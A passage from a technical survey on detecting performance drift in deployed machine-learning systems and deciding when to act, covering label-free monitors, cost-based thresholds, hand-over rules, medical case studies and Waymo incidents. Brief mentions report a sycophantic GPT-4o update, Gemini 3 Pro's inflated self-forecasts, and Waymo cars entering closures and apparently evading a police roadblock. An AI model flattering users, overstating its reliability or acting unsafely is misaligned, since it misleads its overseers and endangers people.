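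One answer is to monitor only patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. The system's overall error rate on these patients is still misleading, because the group contains fewer high-risk patients as doctors come to trust the system. Feng and colleagues instead check whether outcomes still match predictions at each level of predicted risk. If 20% of standard-care patients with a predicted risk of 20% used to deteriorate, that share should stay the same. Their method, a version of Page's cumulative sum, adds up the gaps between outcomes and predictions and raises an alarm when the total since some earlier point becomes too large.

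The method works if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to whether a patient would have deteriorated without treatment. The second is that any bias from doctors' use of unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, stays constant. In a simulation where doctors changed how they used such information just as the system's performance worsened, the method's power fell by 30%.

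Overreliance on a system can also hide its failures. When Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, alarms came much later if the system had deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, because few of those patients went untreated. If the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, the doctors' trust made little difference. Retraining the system on new data delayed alarms too, by a median of 80 observations after a large change. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because retraining had fixed the problem first.

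Randomising treatment would remove this bias, and Feng and colleagues consider it for follow-up appointments after discharge. It would also show whether there is a problem to correct. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the groups. If a share α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other has the outcome, they estimate that each group needs at least

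$$N = \frac{7.68\,m\,(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

cases for a test at the 5% level, where *m* is the average of the two shares. If 60% of patients deteriorate without an alert and 30% with one, *N* is about 21. If the shares are 10% and 8%, it is about 1,570. These sizes give only about an even chance of detection, and an 80% chance takes roughly twice as many. The test can also miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others, because it compares only the averages. Few hospitals would issue random sepsis alerts, so the method is more practical where a wrong prediction does little damage, such as in choosing which articles to recommend.

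## Detecting rising error without correct answers

When labels arrive late, cover only some decisions or never arrive, a team can try to estimate the error rate from the inputs and the system's outputs. Several methods do this well on standard tests, but each depends on an assumption about what has changed, and the team cannot use unlabelled data to check whether that assumption is true.

### The same unlabelled data, several accuracies

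Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a disease. A particular shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the patients with the disease and 30% of those without it. A classifier predicts disease whenever it finds the shadow. Of 1,000 patients, 450 have both the disease and the shadow, and 350 have neither, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. It finds the shadow in 600 patients, 75% of whom have the disease. Of the 400 patients without the shadow, 87.5% are healthy.

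A year later, the classifier finds the shadow in 90% of patients, and nobody has yet confirmed any diagnoses. If this is covariate shift, a patient with the shadow still has a 75% chance of having the disease, and the accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.875 \approx 76\%$$

If the change is label shift, the shadow still appears in 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. It can then appear in 90% of all patients only if everybody is sick, so the accuracy is 90%. The change may also be neither kind of shift. If the disease has disappeared and a new scanner adds a similar shadow to 90% of healthy patients' images, the accuracy is 10%. The hospital's unlabelled data are identical in all these cases.

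Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. Even a team that knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs exactly can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its assumptions leave a single possible value for *q*(*y*|*x*), the new probability of each label given the input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't remove this limit. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, a larger sample gives a more precise picture of the inputs but cannot reveal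 how the labels depend on them.

Once a team has chosen an assumption, the calculation can be simple. Under covariate shift, the team can weight its labelled validation cases by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), as WATCH does. Here, patients with the shadow get a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and patients without it get 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which again gives 76%. Under label shift, the weights are *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*), so sick patients count twice and healthy patients get a weight of zero, which gives 90%.

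Most research has assumed covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have studied label-free estimation mainly under strong assumptions about where a change originates. It addresses cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty. For example, a hospital might buy rural practices and switch its record-keeping software in the same month.

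### Counting low-confidence decisions

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence on the new cases. This estimate is right if the classifier's confidence was accurate for every kind of input and the shift is a pure covariate shift. In the X-ray example, the confidence would be 75% with the shadow and 87.5% without it, averaging 76% on the new cases.

Real networks are rarely that well calibrated, so Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which needs only a rough link between confidence and correctness. The team gives each labelled validation case a score *s*(*x*), such as the classifier's confidence. It then finds the threshold *t* at which the share of cases below *t* equals the share of wrong decisions. The estimated error on *n* new cases is the share of them that fall below the same threshold:

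$$\widehat{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,s(x_i) < t\,]$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation decisions were wrong, and only the 100 least confident decisions had confidence below 70%. If 180 of the next 1,000 decisions are below 70%, the estimated error rate is 18%.

The estimate of 100 errors is accurate as long as the number of right decisions below the threshold equals the number of wrong decisions above it. For example, 60 of the 100 least confident decisions might be right, while 60 decisions above the threshold are wrong. If 50 patients then arrive with a kind of fracture that the classifier has never encountered, and it misses every one with 95% confidence, the number of errors rises by 50 but the number of decisions below the threshold does not change.

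Garg and colleagues prove a guarantee only for an idealised case, a simple classifier that adds up two features. One feature truly indicates the answer, and the other only tends to accompany it. The estimate still converges on the true accuracy if the second feature becomes a better or worse guide to the answer, but it can be too optimistic if the range of the first feature shrinks.

The method was accurate on many real shifts. On re-collected ImageNet photographs, its estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The difference was 1.6 points on Amazon reviews by new customers and 2.7 points on satellite images from other years and regions. These figures are for a version that scores each case by entropy (how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes) after temperature scaling on validation data.

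### Learning where a model goes wrong

A team can also use its labelled data to train a second model that predicts the first one's errors. This may be easier than the original task, because if the first model is mostly good but weak on a few groups of cases, the second only has to recognise those groups. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such predictions in place of the true errors in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor.

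Predicted errors are too inaccurate to use directly, so the researchers convert them into flags. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and an estimate more than $50,000 off counts as a large error. On labelled calibration data, 12% of estimates have large errors. The second model flags the 10% of houses for which it predicts the largest errors, and nine in ten of the flagged houses do have large errors. The researchers search for two thresholds, one for true errors and one for predicted errors, that catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of false flags below a limit, typically 20%.

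After deployment, the monitor only counts flags. If 20% of new houses are flagged, and false flags still cover at most 1% of houses, then at least 19% of the new estimates have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm if this figure exceeds the original 12% by more than Podkopaev and Ramdas's allowances for chance. A more sensitive version compares the 19% with the 9% of calibration houses that had large errors and were flagged. This version can raise an alarm even when the overall rate of large errors hasn't risen, if the second model starts to catch a larger share of them.

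The probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit if false flags do not grow as a share of all cases. In the researchers' experiments, this condition held only about half the time, but when it failed, the share often grew by less than one percentage point.

In one experiment, the researchers tested the method on four sets of tabular data, such as house prices and bike rentals. They removed most examples of one group from the training data, then gradually brought the group back after deployment. The second models predicted errors poorly, typically explaining less than 30% of the variation. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of the shifts that it would have detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the researchers monitored the average predicted error instead of counting flags, they detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. They describe removing the group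 only from the training data, so the labelled calibration data probably still included it. If so, the test favoured the method, because the second model could learn in advance where the first was weak.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained a classifier for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to data up to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate, with an average delay of roughly 430 cases, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

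*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses only a classifier's outputs to predict whether each decision is correct. It computes 12 signals for each case, including maximum confidence, entropy, energy and the gap between the two largest logits. A logistic regression, fitted on labelled data reserved for this purpose, converts the signals into a probability that the decision is correct. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

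The filter then runs a non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated margin. It returns "suitable" if it can reject this hypothesis and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 90% on the test data and 89% on new data, the margin is 5 points, and the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the filter returns "suitable". With only 25 new cases, it returns "inconclusive", because the 4 points between the estimated drop and the margin are only 1.3 standard errors. With so little data, an ordinary drift detector would probably raise no alarm, which a hospital could mistake for evidence that the model is still accurate.

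The filter limits the chance of wrongly returning "suitable", for example to 5%, but only if the estimated probabilities are also calibrated on the new data. If a team knows that the probabilities are 10 points too high there, it can make the margin 10 points stricter, but it needs some labels from the new data to find this out. Pouget and colleagues recommend periodically collecting a small labelled sample, and state that there is no guarantee without information about calibration. They did not make this correction in their own experiments.

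Tests of the filter covered satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments, with the margin set to zero. On the satellite images, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter returned "suitable" in none of those 8,400. It returned "suitable" more than 80% of the time when accuracy rose by more than 3 points, so it was not simply rejecting everything. But the experiments reused 46 samples of new data and three trained models in different combinations, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent tests.

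The filter is designed for covariate shift, and label shift can make its results badly wrong. Suppose the share of patients with the shadow in the X-ray example falls from 60% to 30%. A correctness estimate learned from the old data would put the new accuracy at 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 87.5%, or about 84%, which is higher than before. But if the share fell because nobody has the disease any more, the classifier is wrong about every patient with the shadow. Its accuracy has fallen to 70%, yet with enough patients the filter would return "suitable".

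### Disagreement between models that fit equally well

Validation data often fit several rules. Suppose every septic patient had both a fever and a fast pulse, and every other patient had neither. A model that uses only fever and a model that uses only pulse would both be right every time on these data. If patients then arrive with just one of the two symptoms, the models will disagree about all of them, and one model must be wrong about each patient. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the validation data don't settle the right answer for the new patients.

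The simplest version trains two copies of a network from different random starting points and uses how often they disagree as the estimated error. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, this estimate was off by an average of 18 points, far worse than thresholded confidence, probably because the copies made many of the same mistakes.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look instead for the greatest disagreement among many plausible models. Their monitor, D3M, starts from a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over logits instead of a single set. The network's average prediction is its decision. The monitor also draws 5,000 alternative sets of decisions for the same *m* inputs and finds the set that differs most from the network's own:

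$$\phi = \max_k\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\,\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\,]$$

Here *ȳ*ᵢ is the network's decision on input *i*, and *ŷ*ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the decision in the *k*-th alternative set. Before deployment, the team computes φ for 1,000 random samples of familiar inputs. After deployment, it computes φ for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the values from the familiar samples. The team needs no labels at either step, and it doesn't have to keep the training data, which may contain private medical records.

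The theory covers an idealised two-class version in which the monitor can search every model that fits the old data well. It assumes that the correct answer for each input has not changed. If the true rule is among the models searched, a rise in the network's error means that the network disagrees more with that rule. With enough data, the monitor detects this rise in disagreement, unless the models searched already disagreed with the network at least as much on the old inputs. In that case, the chance of detection is roughly the false-alarm rate, however large the sample. Such earlier disagreement is more likely when the original network was poorly trained.

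The converse does not hold, because disagreement can rise while the network remains right. In the sepsis example, the deployed model may be the one that uses fever, and fever may be the correct guide. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement would imply more error, but it cannot be met. Disagreement would have to rise by more than twice the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. Disagreement is the probability of the set of inputs on which the models disagree, so it can rise by at most that distance. The guarantee against false alarms therefore applies to shifts that leave plausible models in agreement, which is a narrower group than shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

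Amoukou and colleagues raise the same objection to Detectron, an earlier method that trains a new model to agree with the original on old data and disagree on new data. They give an example where the data shift but a perfect classifier stays perfect, and a flexible enough model can still learn to disagree with it. On health survey data with 2,000 or more new cases, Detectron detected at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' own monitor detected 40% to 74%, with 2% to 4% false alarms. The comparison may be unfair to Detectron, which raised an alarm in 66% of batches of 100 cases taken before any shift had begun. A correctly calibrated test should not do that. The researchers had removed some groups from the training data, so it may already have differed from those batches.

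Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three kinds of data known to reduce accuracy: records of heart patients from other hospitals, a re-collected set of CIFAR-10 photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm.

| Data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
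| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

These averages include only training runs that kept false alarms on familiar data below 10%. The researchers kept training with new random seeds until they had ten such runs. A hospital could do the same before deployment, since the check needs only familiar data. But results still varied widely between the selected runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

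### When confidence stays high

Most of these methods infer errors from confidence, so they work worst when the model stays confident as its errors rise. Thresholded confidence and the suitability filter use confidence directly, and D3M uses it indirectly. Its alternative last layers mostly agree, so Nguyen and colleagues add variety by drawing each alternative decision at random from the predicted probabilities. If an alternative layer gives the network's own decision a probability of 90%, the drawn decision will differ 10% of the time. Much of the measured disagreement is therefore ordinary uncertainty. All the alternatives also share the same features, so if a dog produces the features of a cat, they will confidently agree that it is a cat.

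Su and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly three times as far as confidence on unseen subtypes of familiar categories. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points and confidence by 11 on such cases, and they make up 20% of a system's new work. Overall accuracy then falls by 6 points, but average confidence falls by 2.2. A team that tolerates a 5-point drop and monitors average confidence would not be alerted.

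Garg and colleagues measured how much this affects estimates of accuracy. They took broad image categories from the same source as Su and colleagues, and tested on seen and unseen subtypes with changes in image quality and in how the images were collected. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Categories | Thresholded confidence, seen subtypes | Thresholded confidence, unseen subtypes | Average confidence, seen subtypes | Average confidence, unseen subtypes |
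|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| 30 broad categories | 7.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| 17 living things | 4.2 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 26 non-living things | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.1 | 29.9 |

Thresholded confidence was better than average confidence everywhere, but an estimate that is typically off by 11 or 18 points is of little use for detecting a 5-point drop. The table shows the size of the errors but not their direction. Most of the estimates were probably too optimistic, because confidence falls so little on unseen subtypes.

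One remedy is to learn a correction from shifts for which labels exist. Garg and colleagues tried this with a method that estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in average confidence, fitting the correction on altered images of seen subtypes of the 17 living things and then applying it to unseen subtypes. The average estimation error fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still worse than thresholded confidence without any correction (10.2 in that comparison). The relationship between confidence and accuracy was different for unseen subtypes, and more labelled data on seen subtypes could not have revealed this.

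Amoukou and colleagues' second model is a partial exception because it uses the input itself and can learn that the first model makes confident errors on a certain group. But it can learn this only from labelled mistakes. If the calibration data contain no rare fractures, it has no examples of the first model missing them. Like any method that uses only the inputs, it also misses pure concept shift.

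### Mortality models tested on past hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients in the internal medicine wards of seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, using about 900 features such as laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours. The researchers replayed past records rather than running D3M live in any hospital, and used the known outcomes to check whether each alarm was justified.

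In one test, the model was trained on patients from before mid-2017 and applied to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, even though this period includes the first two years of the pandemic. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the methods it was compared with. This is the best evidence that D3M can avoid raising alarms over harmless changes, but it comes from one model and one kind of record.

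In the other test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell substantially. All the methods detected the change, including general tests for change that ignore accuracy, and D3M did about as well as the best of the other methods. The shift was extreme, with 0.8% of the younger patients dying within the period compared with 7.8% of the oldest. A hospital that tracked the average age of its patients would have noticed it. Neither test included a subtle change that did serious harm, which is where a label-free monitor would be most valuable.

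Subasri and colleagues studied a similar model using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, the model estimated the chance that a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The two studies share two co-authors and their patients may overlap, so they may not be independent evidence.

Their detector compares the model's predicted probabilities for old and new patients using maximum mean discrepancy. They chose this combination because it did best on artificial changes, such as added noise. The detector measures whether the predictions have changed, but it cannot by itself distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The researchers scored the model against recorded deaths to find out which changes were harmful.

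The researchers tested differences in age, sex, hospital type and where patients were admitted from, as well as the pandemic and changes in laboratory tests. The detector found no shift between men and women. It found a shift for patients under 65, which was larger for younger groups, and for patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals produced a shift, but the reverse move did not.

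Detected shifts did not always lower every performance measure. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the model's warnings are correct, fell by 0.26. The change in BNP testing lowered AUROC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

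The choice of period can affect whether a detector finds a shift. The detector found none when the researchers pooled all the pandemic data. When they instead moved a 14-day window through the records one day at a time, it found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling had probably hidden a brief change among months of more ordinary patients.

They then simulated a system that updated the model whenever the detector found a shift. This was also a test on past records, replayed in order from March 2019 to August 2020 as though they were arriving live. Detection needed no labels, but updating did, and retraining on the previous 60 days of patients worked best. The researchers report that these updates raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone during the pandemic. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most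 0.56, barely better than guessing. That is hard to accept, because the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on test data from 2019 and 2020 for the groups of diagnoses that the paper describes. The 0.44 may be a misprint, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

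## When a detected change should lead to action

After a detector shows that a system has changed, someone has to decide whether to act. That decision depends mainly on how much harm the extra errors do and how much time and money a response would take.

### Statistical and practical significance

A change is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. It is practically significant if it is large enough to matter. More data make it easier to establish that a change is real, but they don't make it matter more. If a system has a validated error rate *p*, the smallest rise that a test on *n* new decisions will detect 80% of the time is roughly

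$$d = 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's error rate is 10%, the smallest change that a test can reliably detect is about 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 decisions, 0.27 points with 100,000 and 0.027 points with 10 million. A large online service will therefore find a statistically significant change almost every time it tests for one, while a small clinic may miss a change that harms patients.

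A team can avoid both problems by setting a limit in advance on the rise it will tolerate, then comparing that limit with a confidence interval for the actual rise. Suppose the limit is 2 points. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3 points, the rise is real but tolerable. If it runs from 3 to 5 points, the team should act. If it runs from −1 to 6 points, the rise is not statistically significant but could still be harmful, so the team needs more labels.

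A change can also matter in practice without affecting accuracy. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, give the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA. They note that after a covariate shift, a model may still rank patients correctly but put many more of them above the threshold for treatment. If the share above it rises from 10% to 15%, the hospital has to treat 50% more patients. They also describe a breast-screening system whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, even though the AI model had not changed.

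### A tolerated error level from costs

Suppose a classifier makes 200 decisions a day, and each extra error costs $100. Investigating a fault, with staff taking over in the meantime, costs $20,000. Without a response, the fault would last until the next scheduled review in 50 days. If *R* is the cost of the response, *N* the number of decisions a day, *C* the cost of an error and *T* the number of days, the response pays for itself when the error rate has risen by more than

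$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{N\,C\,T} = \frac{20{,}000}{200 \times 100 \times 50} = 0.02$$

If the validated error rate is 10%, the tolerated level is therefore 12%. If each error cost $1,000, it would be 10.2%.

Delay also costs money. If the error rate rises by 5 points, the model makes ten extra errors a day. A detector that takes 15 days to raise an alarm therefore allows 100 more errors than one that takes five, at a cost of $10,000. A more sensitive detector would be faster, but it would also raise more false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary $20,000 response.

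Over 50 days, the 5-point rise would cost $50,000. If the response would prevent all of that loss, it is worthwhile when the probability that the rise is real exceeds 20,000/50,000, or 40%. An alarm may not make a real rise that probable. Suppose harmful changes begin in 10 of every 1,000 weeks, and a weekly test detects 80% of them but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. Over those 1,000 weeks, it raises 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of its alarms are true.

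The team should therefore start with a cheaper step, such as labelling a new random sample. If this second check is independent and equally accurate, about 6.4 true alarms and 2.5 false ones remain, and the probability that the fault is real rises to 72%. Waiting two days for the labels would cost $2,000 if the fault is real, which is acceptable here. If each error could kill someone, the team should instead suspend the system before investigating.

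Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a similar distinction. A sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system may justify suspending it temporarily and notifying the authorities. For a small, gradual change in a screening tool, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. They propose a warning threshold and a higher action threshold, both set in advance, but give no figures because the right values depend on the clinical use. Their paper is a review and does not test how well such thresholds work.

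### When a system should hand over a decision

The same reasoning applies to individual decisions. Let *c* be the system's confidence, *C* the cost of a wrong decision and *H* the cost of handing the case to a person. If a right decision costs nothing, the system's expected loss from deciding is (1 − *c*)*C*. It should abstain when this exceeds the cost of handing over:

$$(1-c)\,C > H \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad c < 1 - \frac{H}{C}$$

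If an error costs 100 and handing over to a person costs 5, the model should hand over when its confidence is below 95%. The cost of handing over, *H*, should include the person's mistakes. If the person's time costs 5 and they are wrong 4% of the time, *H* is 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9, and the threshold falls to 91%.

Suppose the system reports 97% confidence on a certain kind of case but is right only 70% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 3 from deciding, which is less than the loss of 5 from handing the case over, so it decides. The actual expected loss from deciding is 30, six times the loss from handing over.

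Write *t* for the threshold and *r* for the system's reliability on cases of this kind. The system decides when *c* is at least *t*, but it should decide only when *r* is at least *t*. It therefore wrongly keeps a case when

$$r < t \le c$$

which can happen only if confidence exceeds reliability. The extra loss is *C*(*t* − *r*), or 25 in this example. Overconfidence does no harm here if both figures are on the same side of the threshold, such as a confidence of 99% and a reliability of 96%. An underconfident system makes the opposite mistake and hands over cases that it should have decided.

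A higher threshold is a poor remedy. Raising it to 98% would catch these cases, but the system would also hand over every familiar case on which its 97% confidence was justified. A higher threshold would also do little for a system whose confidence is near 100%. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast on Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks was 99%, but it failed 78% of them. With these losses, it would have attempted most of the tasks and lost an average of about 78 on each.

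### Limits that do not depend on confidence

One alternative is a novelty limit, which hands over any input that looks too unfamiliar, however confident the system is. Its value depends on the detector. Suppose a system is confident enough to decide all of its next 1,000 cases, and is right on 98% of the 900 familiar cases and 70% of the 100 novel ones. The table uses the same costs of 100 and 5.

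| Novelty detector | Familiar cases handed over | Novel cases handed over | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4,800 |
| Weak | 5% | 16% | 4,535 |
| Strong | 5% | 80% | 2,935 |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 2,300 |

The weak detector has the best detection rate that Su and colleagues found when using a classifier's confidence to flag unseen subtypes of familiar categories. It reduces the loss by only 6%.

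An organisation can also define operating conditions in advance, such as the patient ages, scanner models or road types for which it has validated the system. Software or staff can often check these conditions without relying on the system's judgement. But a patient of the right age on the right scanner may still have a type of fracture that is new to the system, so operating conditions exclude only the kinds of novelty that somebody anticipated.

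Random audits measure reliability directly. If people check 100 random decisions that the system made with 97% confidence, they should find about 3 errors if that confidence is accurate, and about 30 if the system is really right only 70% of the time. Audits are much less sensitive when the problem affects only a few cases. If the system is right 70% of the time on 5% of its cases and 97% of the time on the rest, the expected number of errors is 4.35, which is hard to distinguish from 3. Audits also happen after the decision, so they often come too late to protect the patient whose case is reviewed, though they can protect future patients.

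### Two failures of driverless cars

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests formed a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes social media videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over.

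Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. The abstention rule uses a fixed penalty for handing over, but the penalty should rise when many cars ask at once. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests an hour and 150 arrive each hour. After three hours, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait an hour and a half. If that wait raises the penalty from 5 to 20, the threshold for deciding alone falls from 95% to 80%.

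A system that abstains also needs a safe state to wait in. The legal scholar Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably deserves a lower classification of automation if it simply stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some of the Waymo cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered requests may have mattered.

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a rolling police roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway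 rides in its other markets. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents.

Waymo had already recalled more than 3,800 cars in June, after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The company updated its software and paused freeway rides (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026), but cars entered another closure five months later.

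These accounts do not show how confident the cars were in either case. A car might enter a closure because it is overconfident, because it fails to detect the signs or because its route planner treats the road as open. A stricter confidence threshold might help with overconfidence but probably not with the other two causes, while keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause.

Waymo's overall safety record does not establish that its cars handle construction closures safely. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Construction closures probably make up a very small part of those miles, so a serious weakness there could have little effect on the average.

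### Gradual rollout, rollback and restriction

A gradual rollout limits the harm a bad update can do before anyone notices the problem. The developer gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares it with the old version over the same days. Both versions receive a similar mix of requests, so the developer can rule out a change in the inputs as the cause of any large difference.

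Suppose a service makes 100,000 decisions a day and an update raises its error rate from 10% to 15%. Releasing the update to 1% of users causes 50 extra errors a day instead of 5,000. By the formula for the smallest detectable rise, the developer needs about 280 labelled decisions to detect the problem, less than a third of a day's supply. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point would take about 28,000 decisions, or four weeks with 1% of users, so the developer should increase the share in stages. Releasing one change at a time also helps, because the effects of overlapping changes are hard to tell apart, as happened with Claude Code.

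Rolling back to an earlier version works if the model or its harness caused the problem, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but not if the world has changed. An older version of the sepsis model would have been applied to the same COVID-19 patients in April 2020, and an older version of the breast-screening model would have received the same altered images. For breast screening, Rotalinti and colleagues recommend recalibrating the decision threshold for the new equipment software.

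A team needs to know what caused a change before it chooses a lasting remedy. It can use version logs and a probe set to check whether the system itself has changed. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and then whether the labels or their definitions have changed. They warn that several causes often act together, and that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much each contributes. Retraining produces a new system, which needs its own validated baseline.

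Restricting a system means withdrawing it from some or all of its uses. Before switching it off, the team should compare its current error rate with that of whatever would replace it. If a classifier's error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, but doctors working without it are wrong 20% of the time, switching it off would cause more errors. A partial restriction may be better. A classifier that is wrong for 5% of outpatients and 40% of intensive-care patients could keep handling outpatients while doctors take over the intensive-care cases.

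California's restriction on Waymo is partial in this way, since the cars can still drive on city streets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company says it will continue freeway testing with trained specialists. These tests could provide evidence that a fix works while avoiding the risk of unsupervised driving.

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The recurrence in November suggests that a software update alone should not be enough. By the rule of three, the cars would have to encounter 3,000 independent, representative closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000.

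### What official bodies say about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects obstacles to monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued it in March as NIST AI 800-4. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards, high-quality labels and agreed baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for fixing a detected problem.

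Some of the obstacles are commercial or legal. Monitoring is expensive, and one participant said vendors have no incentive to build it unless customers will pay. Companies that use another company's model often cannot see how it works, and the logs that would help may contain personal data. The report records what practitioners said and does not measure how common each obstacle is. It also sets no thresholds of its own.

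The UK expert group writes that emerging guidance makes manufacturers primarily responsible for monitoring. Regulators usually use audits and other checks to make sure that manufacturers monitor devices continuously, rather than doing so themselves. The group warns that a change with little effect on overall safety can still be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far mostly asked questions about when a detected change should lead to action. Its draft guidance of January 2025 said that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Later that year, its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how companies define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA stated that the request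 was not guidance and did not communicate its regulatory expectations.

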